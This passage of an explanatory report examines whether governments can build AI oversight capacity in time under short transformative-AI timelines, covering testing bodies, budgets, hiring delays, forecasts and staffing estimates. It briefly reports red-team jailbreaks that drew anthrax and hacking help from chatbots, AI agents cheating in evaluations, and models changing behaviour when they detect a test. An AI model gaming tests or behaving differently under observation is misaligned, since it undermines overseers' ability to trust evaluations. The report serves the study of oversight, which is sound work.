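# Whether governments can build AI oversight capacity fast enough if transformative AI is near

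## What the question asks and which government bodies it concerns

State AI capacity is a government's own ability to understand, test and constrain advanced artificial intelligence. Most of this capacity is new. Britain set up a dedicated testing body in November 2023, and *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) counts ten other countries that have since built something similar. These bodies study frontier models, the general-purpose models at or near the highest capability of their time, and deal with the few developers that train them, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

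Whether government oversight bodies are growing quickly enough depends on how soon transformative AI arrives, meaning AI that changes the economy or the balance of security about as much as the industrial revolution did. People with short timelines think it is likely within about five years. If they are right, bodies that are three years old or younger have only a few more years to become capable of doing a job that keeps growing.

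The question compares how fast oversight capacity grows with how fast the requirement grows. The requirement is the staff, money, access and authority that adequate oversight would need at a given date. A government that starts far behind may be too late even if its capacity grows faster than the requirement. In a hypothetical case, a government currently has a quarter of the capacity it needs, the requirement doubles every year, and capacity triples every year. Capacity catches up after ln 4 / (ln 3 − ln 2) years, or about 3.4, which is too late if transformative AI arrives in two years.

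On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, read a parliamentary committee part of a letter from the directors of the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), the testing body founded in 2023. *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026) warned that "AI capabilities could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them", though the directors called themselves highly uncertain, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). This is a judgement by well-placed people rather than a measurement, and it covers more than government. The directors also saw no reliable evidence that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems. If nobody knows how to control such systems, a government cannot get a method by hiring testers,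 though oversight capacity does give it a way to find out that the method is missing.

### The five parts of capacity

State AI capacity has five parts:

- skilled staff, who can design tests, break safeguards and judge what the results mean;
- money, for salaries, contractors and research grants;
- computing power, since one evaluation can mean running a large model many thousands of times;
- access to models, above all before release, and to what the developer knows about how it trained them;
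- legal authority, to demand information or to order a developer to change course.

If any one of these is missing, a gain in another may be worth nothing. The UK's AI Security Institute had, by its own account, more than 100 technical staff, £66 million a year and priority use of public supercomputers. The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that in April it was the only government organisation outside the United States to test Mythos, an Anthropic model that the company kept from the public because of its hacking ability. In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the institute until US agencies had tested them, and Anthropic withheld its next model, Mythos 5.1 (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). Doubling the institute's budget that week would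 not have let it test Mythos 5.1 before release.

The institute regained access after 17 days, by Cavanaugh and Camilleri's count, when the Trump administration dropped the request. The Straits Times covered the reversal in *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). Britain had no law it could use to contest the loss of access during that time.

Some parts of oversight capacity can substitute for others. Money buys computing power and, up to a point, staff. Legal authority can replace a developer's goodwill as the basis for access. Access also varies in depth, so knowing only that a government body has access doesn't settle much. Accounts of Britain's access differ. The AI Security Institute describes privileged access to companies' "development approaches", whereas The New York Times reported that the institute's researchers receive no information about how the top models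 are trained. Both could be true if companies show the institute how they build safeguards but not how they train their models.

### The bodies and their powers

The EU AI Office and China's Cyberspace Administration can compel developers to cooperate, while UK AISI and its American counterpart rely on voluntary cooperation. The institutes of Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Canada, India and Australia mainly do research and joint testing.

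UK AISI is a research organisation inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It was called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, when Kyle (2025), then technology secretary, told a Commons committee that "security" better described its focus on weapons, cyberattacks and crime. It tests models before and after release with the developers' consent. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a House of Commons report, states that the institute is not a regulator and lists ten gaps in the British framework, including the lack of any statutory power to obtain models. Ministers have so far made narrower commitments. In the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), they promise to explore changes to a cybersecurity bill and to look at how operators might report serious AI incidents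 and near misses.

The American centre has had three names. The Commerce Department turned its US AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, as Robertson describes in *US removes ‘safety’ from AI Safety Institute*. It became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) in autumn 2026, after a presidential order to replace "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" across the executive branch, according to Open Magazine's *Trump Announces ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate US AI Policy* (2026). NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* says the centre's mandate is to sign voluntary agreements with developers and lead unclassified evaluations of risks such as cyberattack and biological or chemical weapons. The mandate also includes guarding American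 technology against burdensome foreign regulation, an unusual duty for a testing body.

In the United States, most of the government's power to constrain AI releases lies outside CAISI. President Trump's order of June 2026, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), lets the director of the National Security Agency decide which models count as "covered frontier models". It also sets up a voluntary scheme for early government access and rules out reading that section as a licensing requirement. In practice the government has gone further. According to Stan, it blocked Anthropic earlier in 2026 from releasing its latest models to any foreign national. By July the White House was dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI, according to Constantin (2026) in *The White House is now deciding who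 gets access to frontier AI*. These interventions reveal little about the government's ability to test models, which has to be judged separately.

The EU AI Office is the part of the European Commission that enforces the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. Its enforcement powers date from 2 August 2026, and Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, lists them in order of severity. The Office can demand documents and can evaluate a model itself or through appointed experts, with access to source code if needed. It can require a developer to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can also fine developers up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, with a lower ceiling of 1 percent or €7.5 million for refusing information or access. Its weakness is staffing rather than legal powers, the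 reverse of Britain's. According to the European Commission's *European AI Office*, it has more than 125 staff, but their work ranges from health to innovation policy, and Christoph describes the unit that oversees the riskiest models as small.

The institutes of the six other countries differ in size and in the ministry they belong to, but none has powers like the EU's. In an early joint exercise in October and November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes ran Llama-3.1 405B, an openly available model from Meta, through three public benchmarks of mathematics, reading and multilingual knowledge. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes acknowledged that some of those benchmarks were probably already too easy for current models. The members wanted to learn how to run a test together rather than to produce new findings about the model.

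China's national internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration, legally requires providers to file their algorithms and public generative AI services with the state for review. China also has a separate research institute like Britain's, which is on the New York Times' list.

### How a government evaluation runs

An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, how it behaves or how well its safeguards hold. Pre-deployment testing is evaluation by an outside body before the model is released.

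Before testing starts, the developer and the government body agree on which version of the model the testers get, for how long, and who may see the results. Under the American order of June 2026, a developer may give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before giving it to other trusted partners, on terms that protect confidentiality and intellectual property. The EU AI Office can require access, though it may first open what the Act calls a structured dialogue.

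Next the testers pick a threat and design tasks that a model can visibly pass or fail. One UK AISI task is a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, which The New York Times reports would take a skilled human hacker about 20 hours. Other tests check whether a determined user can get past a model's safeguards and obtain help that it should refuse.

Software then runs most of the tests. UK AISI wrote an open-source tool for this, Inspect, which several other national institutes now use. The Times' reporter watched four of UK AISI's experts try to get a chatbot to give instructions for making anthrax. It refused their direct requests but eventually complied after they used a custom algorithm to send it thousands of prompts. On another occasion, the team took about six hours to break the safeguards on OpenAI's newest chatbot and obtain hacking tips.

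After the runs, somebody has to read the transcripts, the full records of what the model wrote and did, because a score can mislead in either direction. A model may fail because the test software broke, or pass because it found the answer somewhere it should not have looked. NIST features a CAISI research post on agents that cheat in evaluations. UK AISI also studies whether models recognise a test and change their behaviour. If they do, a clean result is weaker evidence of how the model will act in use. Reading transcripts is slow, skilled work that leaves fewer days for the runs.

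Finally, the testers report any weaknesses first to the developer, which tries to fix them and tells the testers what it did. The testers also share their findings with ministers and, according to the UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet*, with national security partners and foreign counterparts. The public sees only some of the results because they often contain sensitive material. The AI Security Institute argues that the results give governments an empirical basis for deciding whether to intervene.

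UK AISI's tests do not certify a model as safe. techUK (2024), a trade association, reports that the institute describes them as early warnings and a "supplementary layer of oversight". That caution is sound, because a successful attack proves that a gap exists, but a failed one may only mean that the testers ran out of time. UK AISI has found major gaps in every leading model it has tested, so a minister learns more from how many hours and how much skill an attack took than from a bare report that a gap exists.

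### Three standards of "fast enough"

A government could be fast enough in one sense and hopelessly slow in another, so the standard needs fixing before anyone measures anything.

The most modest standard is finding a dangerous capability or a weak safeguard before either leads to serious harm. This takes staff, computing power and access, but hardly any legal authority where developers cooperate. UK AISI more or less met this standard with Anthropic's Mythos, publishing findings six days after the company announced the model and while the public still could not use it. But finding danger before release may not be early enough. In their November letter, de Zoete and Burnikell pointed to AI companies' growing use of AI to build their next models. A system used this way inside a company can be dangerous months before any release, and a body that sees only finished models would notice the danger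 late.

To advise in time, a body must also get its finding to someone with a decision to make, in a form they can use, while the decision is still open. The British record looks good on speed but doubtful on effect. Burnham quoted the institute's letter to Parliament on 30 November, the day after it was dated. In response, he proposed a G20 agreement during Britain's presidency in 2027, and he conceded that the world could not wait for the leaders' summit that November.

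The hardest standard to meet is the ability to stop a release or a training run. This requires legal authority and enough knowledge to apply it to the right model. In Britain, the Commons committee says, voluntary cooperation does not guarantee "action when public and company safety assessments differ". If UK AISI thinks a model is too dangerous and the developer disagrees, the developer decides. The EU AI Office has power over releases because it can order a model off the European market, but such an order would not by itself halt a training run in California.

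Not every government meets these standards in order. The EU has much of the third in law but may lack the people to meet the first. Britain is strong on the first and has almost nothing in place for the third. Timing matters most with open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. A recall order can do little once copies have spread, so a government that wants to stop such a model has to notice the danger, decide what to do and enforce that decision before the model is released.

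## Setting the deadline: how much time short timelines leave a government

Forecasters who disagree about when transformative AI will arrive are often predicting different events. Some predict when AI research will be automated, some when a machine will pass a fixed list of tests, and some when machines will outperform people at everything. These events could be years apart, so a predicted date is of little use to a government that hasn't decided which event it is preparing for.

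### What the forecasts date

The shortest widely read forecasts come from the AI Futures Project, a research group that models AI progress. Its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 10 November 2026) forecasts that a "Superhuman AI Researcher" will probably arrive in 2027. This means roughly AI so good that a company would rather do its research with AI alone than with the world's best human researchers and no AI. AI able to automate all white-collar work is a closer match to transformative AI, and the update gives a 35 to 65 percent chance that it will exist before 2028. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development.

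These dates shortened mainly because of an estimate by METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models. METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it historically had, with a wide range of 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80 percent of the speed-up. Less than three months earlier, an acceleration this large had a chance below 4 percent in even the most aggressive of the project's model runs. A surprise of that size is a good reason to shorten a forecast, but it also casts doubt on the model behind the new one. Lifland and colleagues say they may have made errors in their hurry to publish, but think these are very unlikely to overturn the conclusion.

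Other people have revised their forecasts too. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Paul Christiano, who once led safety work at the US AI Safety Institute, thinks AI could take over within six to twelve months. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030.

Forecasters on Metaculus, a public forecasting platform, give later dates for more tightly defined events. About 1,900 of them put the first "general AI system" at November 2030, and the middle half of their distribution runs from March 2028 to October 2036. A single system must pass a long adversarial Turing test, assemble a complicated model car and do well on set exams and programming problems. For a "weakly general" system, which needs no robotics, the median is September 2027. These figures probably predate METR's estimate. The robotics requirement also makes the 2030 date a poor guide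 for an oversight body, since a system could automate AI research or break into a power company's computers without being able to assemble a model car.

The heads of AI developers have mostly pointed to dates before 2030. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) noted in April 2025 that the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all predicted artificial general intelligence (AGI) within five years. Anthropic also predicted "powerful AI", roughly a system smarter than Nobel laureates in most fields, by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* tried to make that prediction testable and judged it unlikely to come true. Executives raise money on such claims, which is a reason to discount them. The 1,171 employees of frontier developers who signed *Pacing the Frontier* in July 2026 are harder to discount, because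 they were asking for tools that could slow their own employers down. They wrote that the leading companies "believe they could be close to automating AI research".

Surveys of academic researchers have produced much later dates, which vary widely with the wording of the question. In 2023, researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047, but put the same chance on full automation of every occupation only by 2116. Their record since then is poor. Todd (2026) reports in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that in December 2024, more than 1,000 researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving an open mathematics problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026.

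Forecasts from panels that return to the same questions may stay useful for longer. The expert panel in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* expects AI to have major effects on society by 2040, but its members disagree widely about the speed. Volunteers in a survey covered by the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* gave a median forecast of 2030 for AI that beats people at every cognitive task. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* loosely described these volunteers as junior AI professionals worried about AI's consequences, so they hardly represent the field. But their median forecasts for benchmarks of AI research skill were mostly accurate.

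*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, makes the most developed sceptical case. It argues that economic transformation will take decades because organisations adopt new tools slowly. Nothing in the benchmark record refutes this. Todd, who thinks most people underestimated AI, also finds no large effect on GDP or employment so far. But slow adoption is less reassuring about security, because a criminal group can use a capable model long before hospitals and banks have reorganised around it. In *AI will not "launch" again*, Bryson (2026) rejects the idea of a sudden take-off and considers elections, inequality and sustainability more urgent. Her one dated prediction, that AI would not "launch" in the six months after September 2026, is compatible with nearly every forecast above.

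### How fast capability is rising

Measured progress provides a check on all these opinions. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, combines many benchmarks into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The best score on it has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. The points have no natural unit, but the AI Futures Project found that a leading developer's revenue has grown about tenfold for every 15 points. In its November 2026 brief, Epoch gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a record 174, five points above the previous best and ahead of the trend. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied it later that month. Two models are too few to show that progress has sped up, but they make a slowdown look less likely.

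METR measures the length of task, in hours of a skilled person's work, that a model can complete with a given reliability. Todd writes that most forecasters expected the length at 80 percent reliability to reach three hours by the end of 2026, and models got there in April. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), from the same month, Daniel Kokotajlo estimated that this length doubles every 4 months, and Eli Lifland estimated every 4.5 months. If that pace held for two years, three hours would become roughly 120 to 190 hours by April 2028, or three to five working weeks.

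Nobody knows what task length would let a company do without human engineers, so by August the project preferred to measure "coding uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up a developer's software engineers. The project assumed that uplift minus one grows exponentially. Kokotajlo's median guesses were an uplift of 2 in August, a doubling time of five months and an uplift of 20 at full automation of coding. On those guesses, uplift minus one has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 5 × log₂ 19, or about 21 months, so coding would be fully automated in May 2028.

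The starting value is the weak point. METR's study found an uplift of 1.04 to 1.2, which METR thought was too low because AI enthusiasts were less willing to take part. Anthropic's staff reported an average of 4. In the same formula, a starting uplift of 4 puts full automation of coding in September 2027, and 1.04 puts it in spring 2030. This large disagreement about current uplift therefore moves the date by about two and a half years. The doubling time matters at least as much. If uplift is 2 today, a doubling time of ten months instead of five would push the date to early 2030.

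Recent forecasts have mostly underestimated the speed of AI progress. Todd compared forecasts with 18 months of results and found that superforecasters, AI experts and he himself had expected slower progress than occurred, while company leaders had expected slightly faster progress. He had predicted that AI would score 32 percent on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026 and 97 percent in 2030. It reached 94 percent by September 2026. But a forecaster who predicts capability benchmarks correctly can still be wrong about how soon those capabilities will change an economy.

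### How long governments take

Budgeting is the slowest of the routine government processes. A US agency starts preparing its request about 18 months before the fiscal year opens on 1 October. If CAISI discovers a new need in December 2026, it is almost too late to include it in the budget that the president is due to send to Congress in February. The first budget it can shape from the start begins in October 2028. Congress often finishes late, and its stopgap laws generally hold agencies to the previous year's spending. In Britain the Treasury plans a spending review every two years, and the June 2025 review set departments' day-to-day budgets up to March 2029. The EU works within seven-year budgets, and the next one, which the European Commission proposed in July 2025, starts in January 2028. All three can move money between programmes sooner, but usually in smaller amounts.

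Hiring is quicker, unless the job requires a security clearance. The US Office of Personnel Management reported that filling a federal post took about 100 days on average in fiscal 2023, against a target of 80. A top-secret clearance added about eight months in 2024, even excluding the slowest tenth of cases. British vetters aim to complete the equivalent check in 95 days, but the National Audit Office found that they were missing that target in January 2023. The European Commission depends on member states to vet their own nationals, so its delays vary by country. Its open competitions for permanent officials can take a year or more, and the EU AI Office has hired technical specialists on contracts instead. Some testers don't need a clearance, but work involving nuclear or biological weapons is hard to do without one.

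Laws vary most in how long they take. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and the AI Office could enforce its rules for general-purpose models only from August 2026. Britain published its plan for online safety in April 2019, passed the act in October 2023 and began enforcing the first duties in March 2025. The American semiconductor subsidy programme went from a bill in June 2020 to full funding in August 2022.

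The table counts how many complete rounds of each process fit into two, five and ten years, one after another.

| Process | Length | Two years | Five years | Ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring a US official and clearing them for top-secret work | 12 months | 2 | 5 | 10 |
| US budget, from first request to new fiscal year | 18 months | 1 | 3 | 6 |
| British spending review | 24 months | 1 | 2 | 5 |
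| US semiconductor law, from bill to funding | 26 months | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| EU AI Act, from proposal to enforcement | 63 months | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| British online safety law, from plan to first duties | 71 months | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Agencies start a new budget every year, so budget rounds overlap, but counting them end to end shows how often a government can spend, see the result and correct itself. In the two-year scenario, it gets one budget round and no major new law, so it must rely on the powers it already has. That is much worse for Britain, whose institute has no statutory power to obtain models, than for the EU. Five years allow a few corrections to staffing and money, and perhaps a narrow law. Only the ten-year scenario gives a government time to pass something like the AI Act, see how it works and get most of the way through replacing it. Parliaments can legislate in days in an emergency, as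 Britain's did over the coronavirus in March 2020, but an emergency may not come in time to help.

### Why the working deadline comes earlier

A forecast date is when a capability is expected to exist. Testers need to finish preparing by then, because a test built later can only confirm a capability that someone has already exploited or been harmed by.

The deadline also depends on whether a forecast is for a public event or a private one. Metaculus asks when a system will be "devised, tested, and publicly announced", but developers use models before they announce them. The AI Futures Project lists Anthropic's Mythos Preview as in internal use on 24 February 2026, 42 days before its announcement on 7 April. A developer might keep an automated AI researcher for its own use, so testers would need access to unreleased models.

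The Metaculus median for general AI is November 2030, which seems to leave almost four years. The six weeks of internal use have to come out of that time, along with perhaps six months to build and check the tests and another year to hire and clear the people who will build them. The six-month figure is an assumption, generous for simple tasks and tight for dangerous biology. On this schedule, recruitment has to start by about March 2029, with money from the fiscal year that opens in October 2028. American agencies begin preparing that budget in spring 2027, only a few months from now.

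If a superhuman AI researcher arrives at the end of 2027, the same allowances for hiring and test-building mean that recruitment had to start in mid-2026, which has passed. A government that takes the 2027 date seriously has to borrow security-cleared staff from its intelligence agencies, move money it already has and rely on existing powers.

### Planning against a range

These dates move so much that one could object to building public institutions around them. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* reports that Kokotajlo's median for AGI slipped from 2027 to 2028 between January and February 2025. His median for the full automation of coding moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in the first three months of 2026. The Metaculus median for weakly general AI was June 2028 in an earlier snapshot, nine months later than the current median.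 In the comments under *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland agreed that it was "somewhat concerning" that his forecasts and Kokotajlo's had not converged. By November both expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, but largely because of the same METR report.

The objection is right about single dates. A ministry that told Parliament a crisis would come in 2027 would lose credibility if nothing happened. But general AI could arrive earlier or later than any single forecast, and a government can plan for the range of possible dates. On the Metaculus distribution for general AI, oversight that is ready only in ten years has about a three-in-four chance of coming too late. The chance is a little over half if oversight is ready in five years, and somewhat more than a quarter if it is ready in two. Waiting would be sensible only if these estimates were badly wrong.

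At least for staff and money, building capacity too early does less harm than building it too late. If Britain doubled its AI institute's £66 million budget and transformative AI then took until 2040, it would waste at most £66 million a year, and probably less, since testers would still find weaknesses in the models people use.

Rushing legislation is riskier, because a statute that names today's dangers in detail may fit badly by the time anyone enforces it. The European Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act contained no rules for general-purpose models, and legislators had to add them during the negotiations. Powers to demand information and access go out of date more slowly because they don't depend on guessing which capability will matter. Since legislation takes longest, it makes sense to start with those powers.

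The late end of the range deserves some planning too. In August Brendan Halstead, who co-wrote the AI Futures Project's forecasts, gave a 60 percent chance that AI would fully automate coding by January 2030 but only an 80 percent chance by January 2035, even if development went as fast as technically feasible. He has since shortened his timelines, but someone who models this professionally recently saw a one-in-five chance that it would take until after January 2035. If it does take that long, a testing body that used up its resources in two years and relied on borrowed staff who then left would serve a government badly.

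## Estimating what oversight of transformative AI would need

The best-known estimates of what AI oversight should cost cover only work that governments have already assigned to their testing bodies, so they are a lower bound on what oversight would need. A government that expected transformative AI within a few years would also want to do things that these estimates leave out, such as placing its own staff inside AI developers or stopping a training run.

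### What the assigned work would cost

The most detailed estimate comes from the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank. In 2026 it estimated the staff, computing and programme costs of the tasks that the Trump administration's AI Action Plan gives to CAISI, the American testing centre now called CAISSI. A "limited" centre would cost $26 million a year. It would write baseline standards and run core tests on new American and foreign models for risks such as cyberattack, weapons of mass destruction and hidden backdoors. An "equipped" centre, at $84 million, would carry out every task the plan gives it. It would test models more thoroughly and more often, and help set up a network through which banks and utilities report AI-enabled attacks.

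IFP based these figures on a cost of about $350,000 per employee. It calculated this by multiplying $195,200, the top salary on the ordinary federal pay scale in Washington, by 1.8, roughly the ratio of internal operating costs to salaries at NIST, the centre's parent agency. IFP applied this rate to everyone, and concedes that it overstates the cost of administrators and understates that of senior researchers.

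The equipped centre's four workstreams cost $52 million in total. Developing evaluations and standards costs $24.6 million, and monitoring the field and running the evaluations costs $13.7 million. Sharing findings, shaping international standards and dealing with industry cost $10.2 million, and bringing frontier AI experts into government costs $3.5 million. At $350,000 per person, the total pays for about 150 people.

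IFP then adds one support employee for every six to ten technical ones, and 10 percent for other overheads. It budgets another 10 percent of that total for contractors and grants, and 8 percent for computing power. These additions raise the $52 million to between $74 million and $79 million, so the $84 million headline figure must include a few million dollars of other costs.

Some of the inputs look too low. IFP assumes that a set of tests, once built, can run for many years before it needs major updates, which would free the centre's engineers to run the tests instead. But AI has recently outgrown benchmarks faster than most forecasters expected, and if test-building never tapers off, those engineers can't be moved. The eight percent for computing power, about $5 million a year, is also doubtful, because the tasks that testers must set keep getting longer and so more expensive to run.

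IFP describes the support ratio as in line with UK AISI's, but this is hard to reconcile with the institute's staffing. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* put it at about 250 staff in August 2025, of whom only about 90 were technical. Some of the other 160 probably do policy work that IFP counts inside its workstreams, but a budget that covers only testers and a handful of administrators is still likely to be too small.

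IFP also calculates that the United States would spend $850 million a year if it devoted the same share of government spending to its centre as Britain does. That figure depends heavily on what counts as government spending. Total public spending in Britain is about £1.3 trillion a year, and US federal spending is about $7 trillion. Using those totals, the US equivalent of UK AISI's £66 million is only about $350 million. Reaching $850 million requires a much narrower British total, such as departments' day-to-day budgets. A share of spending also measures political effort rather than need, because testing a model costs about the same in a large country as in a small one.

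Jay Obernolte, the Republican congressman behind a bill to write CAISI into law, told a House hearing that the centre would need "closer to $100 million a year", according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. That is similar to IFP's figure, but he gave no calculation. He had earlier proposed an amendment for $100 million and withdrawn it, saying that it wasn't yet possible to know exactly what the centre would need. The committee's senior Democrat, Zoe Lofgren, said she would have supported the amendment.

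European estimates are expressed in staff rather than money. Pour Demain, a think tank, judged the EU AI Office's projected staff and budget inadequate for its enforcement work and recommended at least 160 staff by 2030 to supervise general-purpose models, as Christoph reports. The Office's AI safety unit has just over 40, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. In December 2024 Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, wrote in the European Business Review that the Office as a whole should have more than 200 people, to match the team that enforces the EU's law on online platforms. The Office's workload may also grow, because a revision of the AI Act that the European Commission proposed in November 2025 would make it the sole supervisor of AI systems whose developer also built the underlying model.

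All of these people were estimating what current duties require. Under the AI Action Plan, CAISI's role is to measure and advise. Under the AI Act, the EU AI Office enforces rules whose text dates from 2024. Neither was written for overseeing a company whose AI does most of its research.

### What stronger regimes would add

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has proposed a regime closer to that situation. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) sets out five principles for American legislation, each of which would give the state more to do.

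The first is mandatory risk assessment. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) explains that a developer would have to assess the risks each time it began training a frontier model or using one internally, and would have to disclose serious incidents. The government would need specialists who can find the flaws in a developer's safety argument, and they would have to read several such documents a year from each company.

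Testing by government agencies or licensed private organisations would also become compulsory, covering biology, cybersecurity, loss of control and other national security risks. An agency that can now choose which models to examine would have to examine all of them, and would need a licensing office if it shared the work with private organisations.

Amodei also wants the government to be able to block commercial releases, training and use inside the company, provided that a "well-defined administrative process" prevents arbitrary or secret decisions. Such a process would be expensive, and the IFP estimate doesn't include that expense. Findings that now go to developers as friendly advice would have to withstand challenges from the developers' lawyers and experts, so testers would spend longer documenting each one, and the agency would need its own lawyers.

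Embedded evaluators would work inside each developer with "roughly employee-like access" to its safety practices and risk controls. Anthropic has voluntarily begun embedding outside evaluators in this way. Embedded evaluators would cover the months before a model's release, but they would have to be there even when there is no new model to test.

The last two principles concern speed. Amodei suggests that a developer should wait before using a much stronger new model to help build the next one, and that legislation should moderate the pace of the whole industry. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) gives the wait as 60 to 90 days, and Anthropic has committed to a 14-day version. Someone would have to check that the developer was waiting, probably by inspecting records of which models its researchers and automated agents use.

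A longer wait would make testing easier to staff. If a set of tests keeps 40 people busy for 30 days, about 20 people could finish it in 60, provided the work divides cleanly. But a longer wait wouldn't give a government much more time to build capacity. Gould and Bostock ran the proposal through the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress and found that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days and a 60-day wait by 126, which is less than a quarter of one American budget round. The delays are short because a company can continue its research with the best model it already uses, which is only slightly behind the new one.

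Lifland (2026), writing from outside the industry, makes a more demanding proposal in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*. He argues that making the risks very small would require a slowdown of many years, much longer than the American lead over China. He would pause AI research and development as soon as possible and try very hard to negotiate an international deal to slow down. If the talks failed, he would resume as slowly as the United States could without losing to China.

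A pause would change the kind of staff a government needs. There would be fewer new models to test, but officials would have to know where the large stocks of AI chips are, at home and abroad, and what is running on them. That work suits intelligence analysts, data-centre inspectors and arms-control negotiators better than it suits people who write evaluations. Governments already employ some intelligence analysts and arms-control negotiators, so part of the capacity for a pause exists in agencies that no estimate of AI oversight includes.

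### What nuclear, aviation and drug regulators use

Older regulators show what serious oversight of a dangerous technology requires. In 2024 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission had about 2,800 staff and oversaw 94 power reactors at 54 sites, or about 52 staff per site. It has long kept at least two resident inspectors at each site, and it moves them after at most seven years so that they don't get too close to the operator. Two per site comes to about 108 people, so the commission has about 25 other employees for each resident inspector, although many of them work on medical isotopes, waste and other matters.

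American aviation has thinner oversight. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets manufacturers' own employees do much of the work of certifying aircraft. Around the time of the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes in 2018 and 2019, an FAA office of about 45 people oversaw about 1,500 Boeing employees authorized to do this work, a ratio of one to 33. Several investigations found that the FAA had not properly understood the flight-control software that contributed to both crashes. After a panel blew out of another 737 MAX in January 2024, the agency planned to increase its inspectors at Boeing and Boeing's main fuselage supplier to 55.

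Drug regulation is the most labour-intensive of the three per product. The drug centre of the US Food and Drug Administration had more than 5,000 staff in 2024 and approved 50 novel medicines, or at least 100 staff for each. That ratio overstates the labour needed per review, because most of the staff worked on generics, manufacturing and the safety of drugs already on sale. The time allowed may be a better comparison. The agency aims to complete a standard review of a new drug in ten months, after an initial two-month check of the application, whereas the American order of June 2026 provides for up to 30 days of early government access to an AI model.

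Some of these comparisons fail when applied to AI. A nuclear plant keeps much the same design for decades, so an inspector's knowledge of it stays useful, but an AI developer may replace its best model within months. Nuclear engineers can also calculate how much pressure a vessel will withstand, which gives inspectors a limit to enforce. Nobody can do the equivalent for a frontier model, so even an agency with 52 staff per developer would lack such a limit.

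The burden of proof also differs between drug regulation and AI testing. A drug company has to run clinical trials and convince the regulator, whose staff mostly check the company's evidence, while government AI testers mostly produce the evidence themselves. If the law required developers to demonstrate safety, as Amodei's risk assessments partly would, an agency could manage with fewer people running tests but would need more people able to judge developers' arguments.

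These regulators charge fees to the companies they oversee, a practice that would transfer easily to AI. The nuclear commission recovers nearly all its budget this way, charging more than $5 million a year per reactor, and drug companies pay over $4 million to submit a major application. Fees at that level would be trivial for a frontier developer.

### A low, middle and high requirement

A rough estimate of the staff a stronger regime needs can start with the testing staff, which is the number of developers times the number of risk areas times the number of evaluators per area at each developer. The total also includes embedded staff and support.

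The lowest sensible count for the United States is three developers: OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Counts of six and ten add companies slightly behind them, such as Meta, Microsoft and Amazon. The low case covers only biology, cybersecurity and loss of control, the three risk areas that Amodei names. The middle case adds automated AI research, and the high case also adds chemical and nuclear weapons and the strength of safeguards.

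The number of evaluators is harder to estimate. METR, which works almost entirely on risks from AI agents, had 30 staff, according to *Regulating AI Agents* (2026). If an organisation of that size can follow one risk area at about six developers, each area needs about five people per developer. The low case assumes three people per developer for each area, and the high case assumes eight.

The low case assumes two embedded staff, the same as the number of resident inspectors at a nuclear plant. The middle case assumes five, or roughly one for each risk area, and the high case assumes 15, enough for a team to follow training, security and internal use continuously. Support staff range from one for every six technical employees, which is IFP's ratio, to about 1.8 for every technical employee, which is the British ratio. The middle case assumes equal numbers of support and technical staff. The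 costs use IFP's figure of $350,000 per employee plus its additions for overheads, contractors and computing, for a total of about $454,000 per employee.

| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | 3 | 6 | 10 |
| Risk areas | 3 | 4 | 6 |
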